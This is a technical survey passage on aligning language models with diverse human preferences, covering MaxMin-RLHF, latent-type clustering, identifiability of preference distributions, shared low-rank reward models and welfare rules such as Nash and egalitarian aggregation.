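In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues treat group membership as a hidden variable. Each person belongs to one of a preset number of types, and the learner has to work out which. The paper begins with a lower bound on how badly a single reward must represent a type. Let θ be the pooled weights, θ_u the weights of type u, w_u that type's share of the comparisons, and D a bound on the length of the feature vectors. Then

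‖θ − θ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − w_u) / (4D).

Here ε measures how distinctive type u is, using total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For some reference type j, ε is the total variation between u and j minus the largest total variation between j and any type other than u. With only two types, ε is the total variation between them. The proof uses the fact that the pooled choice probabilities are a weighted average of the types' probabilities, along with a limit on how fast BTL probabilities can change as the weights change. A large difference in choices therefore implies a difference in weights.

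The bound can be loose. In the two-answer population, with a single feature that is 1 for A and 0 for B, D is 1. The minority's weight is −6 and the pooled weight is 0.12, so the true distance between them is 6.12. The minority picks A 0.25% of the time and the majority 88%, so ε is about 0.88 and the bound is 0.88 × 0.6/4, or about 0.13.

The paper's impossibility theorem turns this mismatch into a loss. The alignment gap is the difference, on the objective with the KL penalty, between what type u gets from its own best policy and what it gets from the policy trained on the pooled reward. According to the theorem,

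gap ≥ λ · ε(1 − w_u) / (64β²LD²),

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, β is the strength of the penalty and L is a constant that depends on the policies. Small, distinctive groups therefore face the largest guaranteed loss. (The proof sketch starts from the squared distance between rewards, which would suggest the square of ε(1 − w_u) instead of its first power. The qualitative conclusion would be the same.)

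"Impossibility" is a strong word for this result, because the gap compares a shared policy with the best policy for one type alone. When types have different best policies, any shared policy, including the one MaxMin-RLHF produces, leaves a gap for at least one type. The theorem also requires ε to be positive, so it doesn't apply to a type whose views lie between those of two others. For example, if three types choose A with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, no choice of reference type gives the middle one a positive ε.

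To learn the types, Chakraborty and colleagues use expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard method for data with hidden categories. The algorithm starts with one reward model per type and repeats two steps:

1. For each person, multiply together the probabilities that a type's reward assigns to that person's choices. Assign the person to the type with the largest product.
2. Refit each type's reward to the comparisons of the people now assigned to it.

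The data must show which comparisons came from the same person, but need not show that person's group. Once the rewards have settled, training follows an egalitarian objective by repeatedly finding the type that the current policy serves worst and improving the policy for that type.

Assigning each person to a single type discards the uncertainty about which type they belong to. Suppose two types are equally common, and each of a person's choices has a probability of 0.7 under the first type's reward and 0.4 under the second's. The probability that the person belongs to the first type is 64% after one comparison and 94% after five, but the algorithm treats both cases as certain. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) instead uses these probabilities as weights, so a person who might belong to either type contributes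 to both. Its method trains one language model per type directly on the choices, without fitting a reward first, then searches for a shared policy that keeps every type's shortfall from its own best policy small.

The MaxMin-RLHF experiments used artificial groups. In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the preference data favoured film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% favoured short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long-winded text, while MaxMin-RLHF produced text that was both positive and concise. In larger tests with Tulu2-7B, GPT-4 played users from two groups with different tastes. When the groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times as large as the other, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, worse than guessing.

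The EM algorithm placed all the simulated users in the correct cluster after four iterations. On the same pair of groups, answers from the MaxMin-RLHF model beat those of the original Tulu2-7B in 57.5% of comparisons by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. The single-reward model trained on ten-to-one data won 55% and 45%. But the clustering experiments used equally large groups, so the single-reward model trained on an even mix, which won 56% and 52%, is a fairer comparison. MaxMin-RLHF still did better than that model, but by a smaller margin. Users whom GPT-4 simulates from a handful of written preferences are also easy to sort, and the results don't show that real people fall into such distinct types.

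### What one comparison per person reveals

EM infers a person's type from the pattern of that person's choices. If each person makes just one comparison, there is no pattern, and the data contain only the population average for each pair, which is the share of people who chose each answer.

Chidambaram and colleagues prove that these shares do not determine how preferences vary, even with infinitely many people. In their counterexample, half the population has reward weights β and the other half has −β. If x is the difference in features between two answers, the share choosing the first is

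½σ(⟨β, x⟩) + ½σ(−⟨β, x⟩) = ½,

because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). Every comparison is even, whatever β is, and it would also be even if everyone were indifferent. The same ambiguity exists in lopsided populations. Anyone could replace a subgroup split equally between β and −β with another subgroup split equally between different opposite weights, and every share would stay the same.

Asking each person to pick the best of three answers can remove the ambiguity. Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem that Fox and colleagues published in 2012, which says that with infinitely many people and enough variety in the answers, one such choice per person uniquely determines the distribution of weights. Suppose three answers differ only in length, with feature values of −1, 0 and 1. If half the population has a weight of 2 and half has −2, 44% choose the longest answer, 44% the shortest and 12% the middle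 one. The middle answer's share rises to 24% with weights of 1 and −1, and to 33% if everyone is indifferent. Pairwise comparisons would split evenly in all three populations.

The theorem assumes linear rewards and logistic noise, and it does not give the number of people required. It recovers the mix of preferences in the population but not who holds which preferences. That may be enough to choose a shared policy, since a welfare function needs each type's reward and weight but not its members. It would not be enough to choose a suitable policy for each person.

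Other kinds of information can partly replace a third answer. One is a second choice by the same person, which Shirali and colleagues use in the correction described earlier. They prove that without links between choices made by the same person, no method that minimises an average loss over the data can reliably estimate even the variance of people's preferences.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses people's choices and the time each choice takes to identify the average preference in an anonymous population, which choices alone cannot do. Its model assumes that a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold, so strong preferences tend to produce fast decisions. The proof requires everyone to have the same threshold, so an annotator who is slow out of caution could be mistaken for one with weak preferences.

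Stronger assumptions can also replace extra data. In a toy example with two annotators, *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) recovered both annotators' preferences from unlabelled comparisons by using the correct model of their behaviour, though the correct model is seldom known for real annotators.

### Describing people instead of grouping them

Many differences between people are matters of degree, which makes any division into types somewhat arbitrary. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, describe each person by a list of characteristics x, such as age and education, and write the reward as

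r(x, s, a) = xᵀΘφ(s, a).

The matrix Θ specifies how each characteristic in x changes the weight on each feature of an answer. The parties of Zhong and colleagues are a special case in which x has one entry per party, which is 1 for the party that made the comparison and 0 for the others. If x is the same constant for everyone, the model reduces to the pooled reward.

This model is useful when the people who supply the data differ from those who will use the system. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on feedback from college students and then used by preschool children, who ask what a star is. Suppose students prefer a technical answer to a simple one by 1.8, and children prefer the simple one by 1. If students supply 90% of the data, the average difference is 0.9 × 1.8 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.52, which favours the technical answer. If 90% of the audience are children, the average is 0.1 ×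 1.8 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.72, which favours the simple one. The fitted Θ applies to both populations, so developers can average over the intended audience without collecting new comparisons. If the system knows x when it answers, it can also give each person a different answer.

The matrix has one entry for every combination of a characteristic and a feature. With 20 characteristics and 4,096 features, that is 81,920 unknowns. Lee and colleagues assume that a few hidden factors account for the interactions, which gives Θ a low rank r. With d_x characteristics and d features, the gap in their guarantee is of order

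√(((d_x + d)r + log(1/δ)) / n),

where n is now the total number of comparisons. For r = 3, the term (d_x + d)r is 12,348. The method estimates the hidden factors from one part of the data, then uses the rest to build a pessimistic policy. Because the fitting problem is not convex, the guarantee requires a starting estimate close to the true matrix. The method had smaller gaps than earlier ones in simulations and on PersonalLLM, a benchmark with varied reward models.

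Developers must record relevant characteristics of the person making each comparison, and the combinations of characteristics and answers must vary enough to estimate each entry of Θ. The model assigns the same rewards to people with identical recorded characteristics. If two students of the same age and education disagree about religion, and x does not include religion, the model treats their disagreement as noise, just as pooling would.

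### Different values or different reliability

People may also give different answers because some apply the same standard less reliably. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025), Liu, Lu and Sun assume that everyone shares one reward r, and that a person with characteristics x chooses a over b with probability

σ(c(x) · (r(a) − r(b))).

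The factor c(x) measures reliability. People with a large positive c(x) nearly always pick the better answer, and those with c(x) = 0 pick at random. People with a negative c(x) tend to pick the worse answer, which the paper attributes to a lack of expertise or to adversarial behaviour.

Since choices depend only on the product of c and r, doubling every c and halving every r does not affect the choices. The paper fixes the scale by giving c(x) a known component that is not zero everywhere. The fitting algorithm then alternates between improving the reward and improving reliability, holding the other fixed each time. The output is a single reward with confidence intervals, so there are no parties to weigh against one another.

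Unequal reliability can be distinguished from different values only when the same people compare several pairs of answers. A single pair is not enough, however many people compare it. Suppose a reliable person picks a over b 88% of the time and c over d 73% of the time. In log-odds, the natural scale for the BTL model, these are 2 and 1. Someone with the same values and half the reliability has log-odds of 1 and 0.5, and so picks a 73% of the time and c 62% of the time. Someone with different values might have log-odds of 1 and −1, and so pick a 73% of the time but c only 27%. Reliability multiplies all of a person's log-odds by the same factor, while different values generally change their ratios. In the model of Lee and colleagues, if reliability depends linearly on the recorded characteristics, differences in reliability alone give Θ a rank of one. A higher rank means that people also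 differ in what they value.

Even with many pairs, developers cannot tell whether a person's values are exactly the opposite of everyone else's or their reliability is −1, because both would produce the same choices. Developers would need outside evidence, such as how the person answers questions with an agreed correct answer. When c(x) is negative, the model counts a person's choice of b over a as evidence that a is better. This would be a serious mistake if such people are a sincere minority, because their votes would count against the options they prefer.

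### Groups and individuals with divided views

A group that counts as one party may contain people who disagree. If the two camps from the two-answer example are factions of a single party, the party's fitted reward has the same bias as the pooled reward, no matter how many comparisons the party supplies. The estimate also depends on which members answer. If the annotators shift from a 60–40 split to 40–60, A's share falls from 53% to 35%, and the fitted difference changes from +0.12 to −0.60. The party's reward would appear to change even if no member changed their mind, so the party would not be a persistent source of preferences.

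If developers recorded which annotator within a party made each comparison, they could detect such factions by checking whether the same people consistently take the same side. They could then split the party, but each part would have fewer comparisons, and they would have to choose new weights. Splitting can also be difficult because people belong to several groups at once.

Treating every individual as a party avoids disagreement within groups but still assumes that each person's preferences fit a single reward. Flanigan and Si (2026) question this assumption in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. In their model, a person judges a decision rule by several priorities, each of which ranks all possible rules. Someone deciding how an automated system should handle trolley problems might want it to save as many people as possible, protect close relatives, and avoid harming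 some groups disproportionately. A single reward can still represent the person's preferences if they always trade off these priorities at fixed rates within each case.

Some priorities, however, concern the rule as a whole. A person who wants two groups to receive equal numbers of donated kidneys has no reason to favour either candidate in a single case, because the right choice depends on who receives the other kidneys. If this is her only priority, her answers to separate comparisons could be identical to those of someone who does not care about equality. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of individual cases cannot reveal the most strongly interdependent priorities, even if the learner knows that such priorities might exist.

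Another problem is that the BTL model represents conflict between priorities and indifference in the same way, as a 50% choice rate. A person forced to choose between saving their mother and saving 1,000 strangers may have no settled answer. Someone choosing whether a trolley should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag may also have none, but because nothing important is at stake. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) raises the similar question of whether disagreement observed across a whole population reflects lasting differences between people, responses that a forced choice conceals, or both.

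Flanigan and Si simulated people who resolved such conflicts in ways the learner did not expect, for example at random or by always following one priority. The resulting errors were large on some measures and modest on others. Letting them say they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences, even when they didn't specify whether they were conflicted or indifferent. These results come from simulations with known features, so the size of the benefit for language models is uncertain.

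With existing data, counting each priority as a separate party would not solve the problem, because nobody records which priority decided a given comparison. The EM methods above don't help either, since they assume all of a person's choices come from one type. Flanigan and Si propose asking people about their priorities directly, through text or structured questions, and using the answers to interpret their comparisons.

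## Estimating every party's reward from limited comparisons

Once the parties are fixed, each needs its own estimated reward. Estimating the rewards separately can require hundreds of thousands of comparisons, and few people will make that many. Zhong and colleagues reduce this number by assuming that the parties, however much they disagree, judge answers by the same few hidden features.

### The shared low-rank reward model

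Each party m still has a linear reward with d weights θ_m, one for each feature of an answer. The new assumption is that

θ_m = Uα_m.

All parties share the matrix U, which has d rows and r orthonormal columns, with r much smaller than d. Each column defines a hidden feature, a fixed mixture of the original features. The vector α_m contains party m's r weights on the hidden features.

Suppose four original features count an answer's technical terms, long sentences, jokes and informal words, and the columns of U are (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6). The first hidden feature roughly measures how technical an answer is, and the second how playful it is. A party with weights (1, 0) likes technical answers, while a party with weights (−1, 1) dislikes them and likes playful ones. If one answer has one more technical term and one more long sentence than another but otherwise matches it, the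 first hidden feature differs by 1.4, so the first party picks that answer 80% of the time and the second party picks it 20% of the time. Pooling the two parties' choices gives an even split, from which nothing can be learned. If each choice is labeled with the party that made it, both parties' choices help estimate how much technical terms and long sentences count relative to each other, even though the parties want opposite things.

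The joint estimate chooses U and all the α_m together to maximise

Σ_m Σ_i log σ(⟨Uα_m, φ(winner) − φ(loser)⟩),

where i runs over party m's n comparisons. The data cannot determine U completely, because rotating its columns and rotating every party's weights to match leaves each θ_m unchanged. This is harmless, since only θ_m affects the rewards. A more practical difficulty is that U and α_m are multiplied together, which makes the problem non-convex. An algorithm may settle on a solution that is not the best one, whereas the theory describes the exact maximum. Developers must also choose r.

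The shared model can greatly reduce the number of weights to estimate. With 1,000 features, five hidden features and 1,000 parties, separate estimation has a million unknown weights. The shared model has 10,000, or an average of ten per party, with 5,000 in U and 5,000 in the parties' own lists.

### Diverse parties and varied comparisons

The data can reveal a hidden feature only if some parties care about it. The diversity condition of Zhong and colleagues requires the average of the matrices α_mα_mᵀ over all parties to have a positive smallest eigenvalue and a largest eigenvalue at most a constant times the smallest. Any two parties may have identical preferences, as long as preferences vary enough across the whole group.

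Requiring a positive smallest eigenvalue rules out little, because if the parties' weights span only three dimensions, r can be set to 3. The limit on the ratio is more restrictive. Suppose there are 1,000 parties and two hidden features. If half the parties have weights (1, 0) and half have (0, 1), both eigenvalues are 0.5. If 999 parties have weights (1, 0) and only one has (0, 1), the eigenvalues are 0.999 and 0.001. The second feature then affects only one party's choices, so the other 999 parties' choices don't help in learning it. The limit on the ratio excludes populations like this one.

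Zhong and colleagues also assume that the expected matrix of feature differences, Σ\*, has all its eigenvalues between two positive constants, so the comparisons cover every direction in feature space. This is stronger than requiring the comparisons to cover only the best policy well. They note that adding a small multiple of the identity matrix can handle a Σ\* that has no inverse.

### The error bound and its proof

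If n is also well above d + log(M/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ every party's estimate satisfies, up to a constant,

‖θ̂_m − θ_m‖²_Σm ≤ (r² + dr² log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n.

Σm is the matrix of feature differences in party m's own comparisons, so, as in the standard analysis, an error counts most in the directions that the party's data covers. The first term does not shrink as more parties join. The second term is the error from learning U, which all M parties share. The third term ensures that the bound holds for every party at once.

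We can illustrate the proof with d = 1,000, r = 5 and M = 1,000, leaving out constants and the confidence term. With many more comparisons than features, each party's Σm is within 10% of Σ\*, so an error that is small for one party's comparisons is also small for another's.

The next step bounds the sum of the parties' squared errors, multiplied by n. The true and estimated matrices of weights both have rank r, so their difference has rank at most 2r. Noise in the choices can therefore distort the fit along at most ten directions instead of 1,000. Fitting noise along given directions adds about r per party to the bound, or 5,000 in total, and the freedom to choose the directions adds rd log d, or about 34,500. The bound is therefore about 39,500, which averages 40 per party.

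The average error could be small even if a few parties had very poor estimates. To rule this out, Zhong and colleagues use the Davis–Kahan theorem, which guarantees that matrices close to each other have similar leading directions. With diverse parties, the squared error in U is at most about r/M times the total error, or 0.005 × 39,500 ≈ 198. Once U is nearly right, estimating a party's own five weights adds only about 5.

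This step also shows why the diversity condition matters. The multiplier is 0.002 in the example with two hidden features and evenly divided parties, but 999 with the lone dissenter, which makes the bound useless.

### Pooled, joint and separate estimates

The squared error times n can now be compared across methods, again without constants or the confidence term:

| Estimate | 1,000 parties | 100 parties |
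|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | 1 | 10 |
| Joint, averaged over parties | 40 | 350 |
| Joint, guaranteed for every party | 198 | 1,752 |
| Separate | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The pooled figure is the smallest, but it leaves out the bias of pooling. If there are 1,000 parties and one party's weights are 0.1 away from the pooled weights, joint estimation becomes better than pooling for that party at about 17,000 comparisons per party, and separate estimation does at about 94,000.

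With 100 parties, the joint guarantee is worse than the separate one, and the two are equal at about 177 parties. Joint estimation itself may still be more accurate with 100 parties, since the shared model has 5,500 unknowns instead of 100,000 and the bound on its average error is about a third of the separate figure. The joint guarantee for every party is r times that average bound, because the proof gets from the average error to each party's error by multiplying by r. A developer with few parties could fit both models and see which better predicts comparisons left out of the fitting.

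### People who make only a few comparisons

The most serious objection is to the requirement that the number of comparisons, n, be well above the number of features, d, for every party. If n is less than d, a party's Σm has no inverse and cannot be close to Σ\*, so the first step of the proof fails.

Where the requirement holds, separate estimation already works fairly well. With 1,000 features and 10,000 comparisons from each of 1,000 parties, the error is about 0.32 for separate estimates and 0.14 for joint ones, but this improvement takes ten million comparisons in total. The theorem shows that joint estimation can improve estimates that are already usable, but not that it can make estimates usable when each party has made only a few comparisons, which is when help is most needed.

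Real data sets fall far short of the requirement. PRISM contains about 8,000 conversations with roughly 1,500 people, or five to six conversations each. Even ten comparisons per conversation would give only 50 to 60 per person, while LLaMA 7B has 4,096 features. The simulations by Zhong and colleagues, by contrast, use 24 features and at least 150 comparisons per party.

Treating groups as parties raises the number of comparisons per party, n, but lowers the number of parties, M. If each conversation yielded ten comparisons, PRISM would hold about 80,000. With 1,000 comparisons per party, the minimum for 1,000 features, that is enough for 80 parties, fewer than the roughly 177 at which the joint guarantee starts to beat separate estimation. Using fewer features would ease both problems, but the remaining features would have to capture what the parties disagree about.

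The requirement may be needed only for the proof, not for learning itself. In the example with 1,000 parties, the shared model has only about ten unknowns per party, so the number of unknowns doesn't rule out learning from a few dozen comparisons each. The guarantee of Lee and colleagues depends only on the total number of comparisons, but their model cannot capture differences between people with the same recorded characteristics.

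### Nonlinear shared features

Park and colleagues replace the matrix U with a function ψ, which can be a neural network, to turn the d original features into r hidden ones. Each party still has its own r weights, and its reward is the weighted sum of the hidden features. They again fit the model by maximising the joint likelihood, then find a separate pessimistic policy for each party.

Their diversity condition is similar to the one above. They also assume that the true rewards have this form and that the hidden features are essentially unique, meaning that if two versions of ψ predict almost the same rewards for a diverse set of parties, one must be almost a rotation of the other. They prove this uniqueness for linear functions when the features vary in every direction. For neural networks they assume it, which is a strong assumption because networks with quite different internal features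 can produce similar outputs.

Up to constants, each party's policy falls short of the best one for that party by at most

C\* · √(r log N / (Mn) + (r + log(M/δ)) / n).

C\* is the coverage constant for the party's best policy, and log N measures the size of the class of possible reward functions. The first term is the error from learning ψ, which uses everyone's data, while the second depends only on the party's own comparisons. In the linear case, log N is of order (d + M)r, apart from logarithms, and the leading terms under the square root become (r² + dr²/M)/n, as in the result of Zhong and colleagues. Park and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order C\*√(r/n), so in the linear case the two bounds differ by a factor of √r, or about 2.2 when r = 5.

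The method extends to people who were not in the original data. The learner keeps ψ fixed and uses the newcomer's comparisons to estimate only r weights. The bound has the same form, except that log(M/δ) becomes log(1/δ) because there is only one new person. The method helps much less when the newcomer's preferences depend on a feature that none of the earlier parties cared about, because no choice of r weights can represent that preference.

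However, the analysis by Park and colleagues also needs many comparisons per person. It assumes that the data reproduce the expected pattern of feature differences to within 10% for all candidate functions ψ at once. In the linear case, this takes about d comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem on newcomers makes the same assumption, although estimating five weights on known features should intuitively take far fewer comparisons.

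*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) applies the idea of sharing to low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the usual way developers adapt large models. LoRA leaves a model's original weight matrices unchanged and adds a correction to each one, written as the product of two thin matrices. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and a correction of rank 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The paper's method, P-ShareLoRA, gives each person a reward model but shares part of the correction across everyone.

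P-ShareLoRA does not require a linear reward or a shared set of features with linear weights on top. Its theoretical analysis shows that the shared corrections can approximate the best low-rank structure of the true parameters, and that the method needs fewer samples than either full training or LoRA without sharing. Experiments on Reddit posts and their summaries support this advantage. But if people share one of the two thin matrices, each person still has 32,768 numbers to estimate for a single weight matrix, far more than the five weights in the linear example.

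### Minorities with little data

MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate reward model for each group, so a small group's model depends on very little data. To help minority groups, *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) learns features the groups share as well as what is specific to each group, then trains a policy on the resulting rewards.

One of its experiments used 10,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, the data set on helpfulness and harmlessness. If a minority supplies 1% of them, its reward is estimated from about 100. The policy's answers won 34% of the time by the minority's standards, compared with 33% for MaxMin-RLHF. The minority's average score also improved at shares of both 1% and 10%. The paper describes this experiment as one of the less favourable settings for its method.

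A gain of one percentage point is weak evidence, because each winning rate would have a standard error of about 1.5 points even with 1,000 test prompts. The diversity condition also suggests why the benefit should vary between minorities. A small group that weighs familiar considerations in an unusual way can use features learned from the majority's data, as the party that disliked technical answers did in the first example. But sharing cannot supply the missing information when a group cares about something the majority ignores, as with the lone dissenter.

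### Diversity and fast learning

Kang (2026) argues in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* that a version of the diversity assumption, which the results so far treat as a convenience, is both necessary and sufficient for learning quickly. In Kang's setting, each user receives a personal answer. The rewards again combine shared features, which may come from a neural network, with each user's own weights. Users choose the best of K answers, and when K = 2 this is the BTL model.

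Kang measures the loss from the answer that the learner currently ranks first for each user. The main assumption is a reward gap, meaning that for every user and nearly every prompt, the best answer's reward exceeds every other answer's by at least some fixed amount. If that amount is 0.2 and every estimated reward is within 0.1 of the truth, the learner ranks the right answer first and loses nothing. Kang proves that the average loss is therefore either zero or above some fixed level, and that the probability of a positive loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

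Offline, the expected loss decays exponentially with the number of comparisons, so reducing it to ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons. Cutting ε by a factor of 100 adds a fixed number of comparisons, whereas the classical 1/ε² rate would require 10,000 times as many. Online, the probability of a mistake shrinks exponentially from round to round, so total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. These rates don't contradict the slower lower bounds described earlier, because those bounds allow the best two answers to be arbitrarily close.

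Kang's diversity condition requires users to reveal only the features that can change somebody's best answer. It concerns alternative models that have almost the right weight for every user but the wrong features, and so recommend worse answers. The condition holds if every such model also changes users' rewards by at least a fixed amount on average, which makes the error visible in their choices. User weights that span all the hidden features are sufficient but not always necessary, because a feature that shifts rewards by at most 0.3 can never overturn a lead of 1. When the condition fails, according to Kang, any learner in a broad class has regret that grows at least like log T.

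The claim that diversity is necessary needs qualification. Kang's offline theorem assumes the reward gap and some regularity conditions, but not diversity. Under those conditions, Kang proves that any model that recommends worse answers also fits users' choices worse, by at least a fixed amount γ. If diversity failed, some models would contradict this result by recommending worse answers while changing users' rewards, and hence the fit, by arbitrarily small amounts. Diversity therefore seems to follow from the stated conditions, in which case the logarithmic lower bound would never apply. It is safer to say that weak diversity makes γ small and so increases the amount of data required.

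That amount can be very large, because the number of comparisons in the guarantee grows as 1/γ². With two answers per question, rewards between −1 and 1, and γ = 0.01, making ε ten times smaller adds about 21 million comparisons. The number also grows with the population. A model that is wrong about only one of M users changes the average fit by at most order 1/M, so γ shrinks at least that fast. The total in the guarantee therefore grows at least as fast as M², and the number per user grows at least as fast as M. Kang's analysis doesn't require a set number of comparisons from each person, but it doesn't guarantee that a few dozen each would be enough.

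The reward gap is also a strong assumption for language, where two answers may differ only by a comma. Kang defends it by noting that annotators often disagree about such close pairs, and suggests treating imperceptibly different answers as equal in quality.

Even with a clear gap, learning each user's best answer may not be enough to choose one policy for everyone. Suppose one party gives answers A, B, C and D rewards of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.4, and another gives them 0, 0.5, 1 and 0.4. A personalised system needs to know only that the first party's favourite is A and the second's is C. A shared policy that must pick the single answer best for the worse-off party should pick B, so the learner has to distinguish B from D, even though confusing them would cause no regret in Kang's sense.

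Kang's simulations illustrate the positive result. Ten users each had 100 prompts and 100 candidate answers, with ten hidden features and weights that varied widely across users. Over 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 comparisons per user, nearly all the regret came early. In offline tests with 10, 50 and 100 users, the loss fell roughly exponentially as the data grew. None of these simulations tested what happens without diversity across users.

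Results with real language models are mixed. Kang cites two 2025 papers in which personalised methods outperformed methods that treat everyone alike, but also cites Rezk and colleagues (2025), who found that methods without personalisation often did as well or better, both at predicting people's choices and in the quality of the resulting answers. Kang suggests that personalisation helps only when users differ in ways that affect the best answer. A shortage of comparisons per person could produce the same pattern, because a pooled estimate has much less random error. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to vary user diversity and the number of comparisons per person independently.

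## Choosing what the shared policy should maximise

With a reward estimate for each party, a developer can predict how much any policy is worth to each of them. When no policy is best for everyone, the developer needs a welfare function to combine the parties' values into one number to maximise. Suppose three candidate policies have these values for two parties:

| Policy | Party 1 | Party 2 | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
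|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 1 |
| Q | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3 |
| R | 4 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 3.7 | 3.5 |

The utilitarian rule maximises the average and picks P. The Nash rule maximises the geometric mean, or equivalently the product, and picks Q. The egalitarian rule maximises the minimum and picks R.

### The isoelastic family

Zhong and colleagues take all three rules from one family, the isoelastic welfare functions. If u_m is party m's value, a member of the family maximises

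- Σ_m u_m^α when 0 < α ≤ 1,
- Π_m u_m when α = 0,
- −Σ_m u_m^α when α < 0.

The utilitarian rule is α = 1 and the Nash rule is α = 0. As α falls towards −∞, the smallest value dominates the sum and the rule approaches the egalitarian one. In the example, P is best when α is above about 0.52, R when α is below about −2.4, and Q in between.

Six conditions from social choice theory single out this family:

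- Monotonicity: if one party gains and nobody loses, welfare rises.
- Symmetry: swapping two parties' values leaves welfare unchanged.
- Continuity: small changes in the values never make welfare jump.
- Independence of unconcerned agents: parties who get the same value from two policies don't affect which policy ranks higher.
- Independence of common scale: multiplying everyone's values by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking.
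- The Pigou–Dalton principle: moving value from a better-off party to a worse-off one, without changing the total or making the first party the poorer of the two, never lowers welfare.

With three or more parties, the first four conditions imply that welfare is a sum Σ g(u_m), with the same increasing function g for everyone. Adding independence of common scale means that g must be a power or the logarithm. The logarithm gives the Nash rule because the log of a product is a sum of logs. The Pigou–Dalton principle requires each extra unit of a party's utility to count for no more than the one before it, which rules out α above 1.

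The plain minimum isn't quite a member because it violates monotonicity. If the worst-off party stays at 1, raising another party from 2 to 3 leaves the minimum unchanged. The leximin rule avoids this by comparing the worst-off parties first, then the second worst-off, and so on, but it isn't continuous. Zhong and colleagues use the minimum for simplicity.

Symmetry is also a substantive choice, because it rules out weighting parties by the number of people they represent.

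### What comparisons leave out

The family requires values that are positive and comparable between parties. Rewards estimated from comparisons have neither property. The BTL model determines only differences in reward, so it does not fix the zero point of each party's reward.

Suppose party 2's values in the table all rise by 10. The probability of every comparison stays the same, but the policies' values are now (10, 11), (6, 13) and (4, 13.5). The utilitarian rule still picks P, and the Nash and egalitarian rules switch to P even though nobody's preferences have changed. Within the family, only the utilitarian rule is independent of individual zeros, meaning that its choice never changes when a separate constant is added to each party's values.

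A linear reward equals 0 when all the features are 0, but which answers have that reward depends on how the developer defined the features. If the features are measured relative to a default answer, that answer has a reward of 0 for every party, including one that finds it offensive.

Comparisons determine a scale for each party's reward, but the unit of that scale depends on how noisily the party chooses. One unit is the difference in reward at which a party picks the better answer 73% of the time. Suppose one person picks their preferred answer 95% of the time, which implies a reward difference of 2.94. Three others prefer the alternative and care just as much about the outcome, but they read less carefully and pick it only 70% of the time. Their differences are 0.85 each, or 2.54 in total, so the utilitarian rule chooses the first person's answer.

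If everyone's zero is already fixed, the Nash rule's choice doesn't depend on the scale of any party's values. Tripling party 2's original values triples the product for all three policies, so Q still wins. The same change would switch the average's choice from P to Q and the minimum's from R to Q. No other rule in the family is independent of individual scales in this way.

Comparisons alone therefore don't justify any member of the family. The utilitarian rule requires a reason to treat one party's unit of reward as equal to another's. The Nash rule requires a zero point for each party, and the egalitarian rule requires both. A developer could rescale each party's rewards so that its worst answer scores 0 and its best scores 1, but a party that barely cares about the outcome would then count as much as one for which it is vital.

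### Adding a constant to make values positive

The 2026 version of the paper by Zhong and colleagues obtains positive values by adding a fixed constant C₀ to every party's value before multiplying. The choice of constant can change the policy. Suppose answer X gives two parties rewards of 1 and −0.6, while answer Y gives each of them 0.1. Then

- with C₀ = 1.5, X scores 2.5 × 0.9 = 2.25 and Y scores 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56, so Y wins;
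- with C₀ = 5, X scores 6 × 4.4 = 26.4 and Y scores 5.1 × 5.1 = 26.01, so X wins.

The switch happens at C₀ = 3.05. For large C₀, log(C₀ + u) is close to log C₀ + u/C₀, so the product ranks policies almost exactly as the sum of values does. X has the higher average, 0.2 against 0.1. The Nash rule therefore approaches the utilitarian rule as C₀ grows.

Cautious developers tend to choose a large constant. If they know only that rewards lie between −5 and 5, they must set C₀ above 5 to keep every possible value positive, and in this example a constant that large is enough to select X.

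With a fixed constant, the Nash rule is also no longer independent of the scale of each party's rewards. Suppose C₀ = 1.5, and party 1 becomes more consistent and its estimated rewards double. X now scores 3.5 × 0.9 = 3.15 and Y scores 1.7 × 1.6 = 2.72, so X wins instead of Y.

### Nash bargaining

The 2024 version followed John Nash's theory of bargaining instead. Each party has its own zero u⁰_m, the least it would accept, and the rule maximises

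Π_m (u_m − u⁰_m), subject to u_m > u⁰_m for every party.

Adding a constant to a party's rewards adds the same constant to its zero, so the two cancel. Multiplying the rewards by a positive number multiplies every policy's product by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The rule's choice therefore doesn't depend on the origin or scale of each party's rewards. This is consistent with the earlier result that only weighted sums of rewards keep the same ranking when arbitrary constants are added, because that result covers rules that score an answer from its own rewards alone, while the bargaining score also depends on the outcome that sets the zero.

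Zhong and colleagues set that zero at the reward of the party's worst answer to the prompt. This is easy to compute once the reward is known, but it makes the choice depend on answers nobody would want. In the X and Y example, if the worst available answer gives both parties −1.5, the scores are the same as with C₀ = 1.5, and Y wins. If the developer then adds an answer worth −5 to both, X wins instead.

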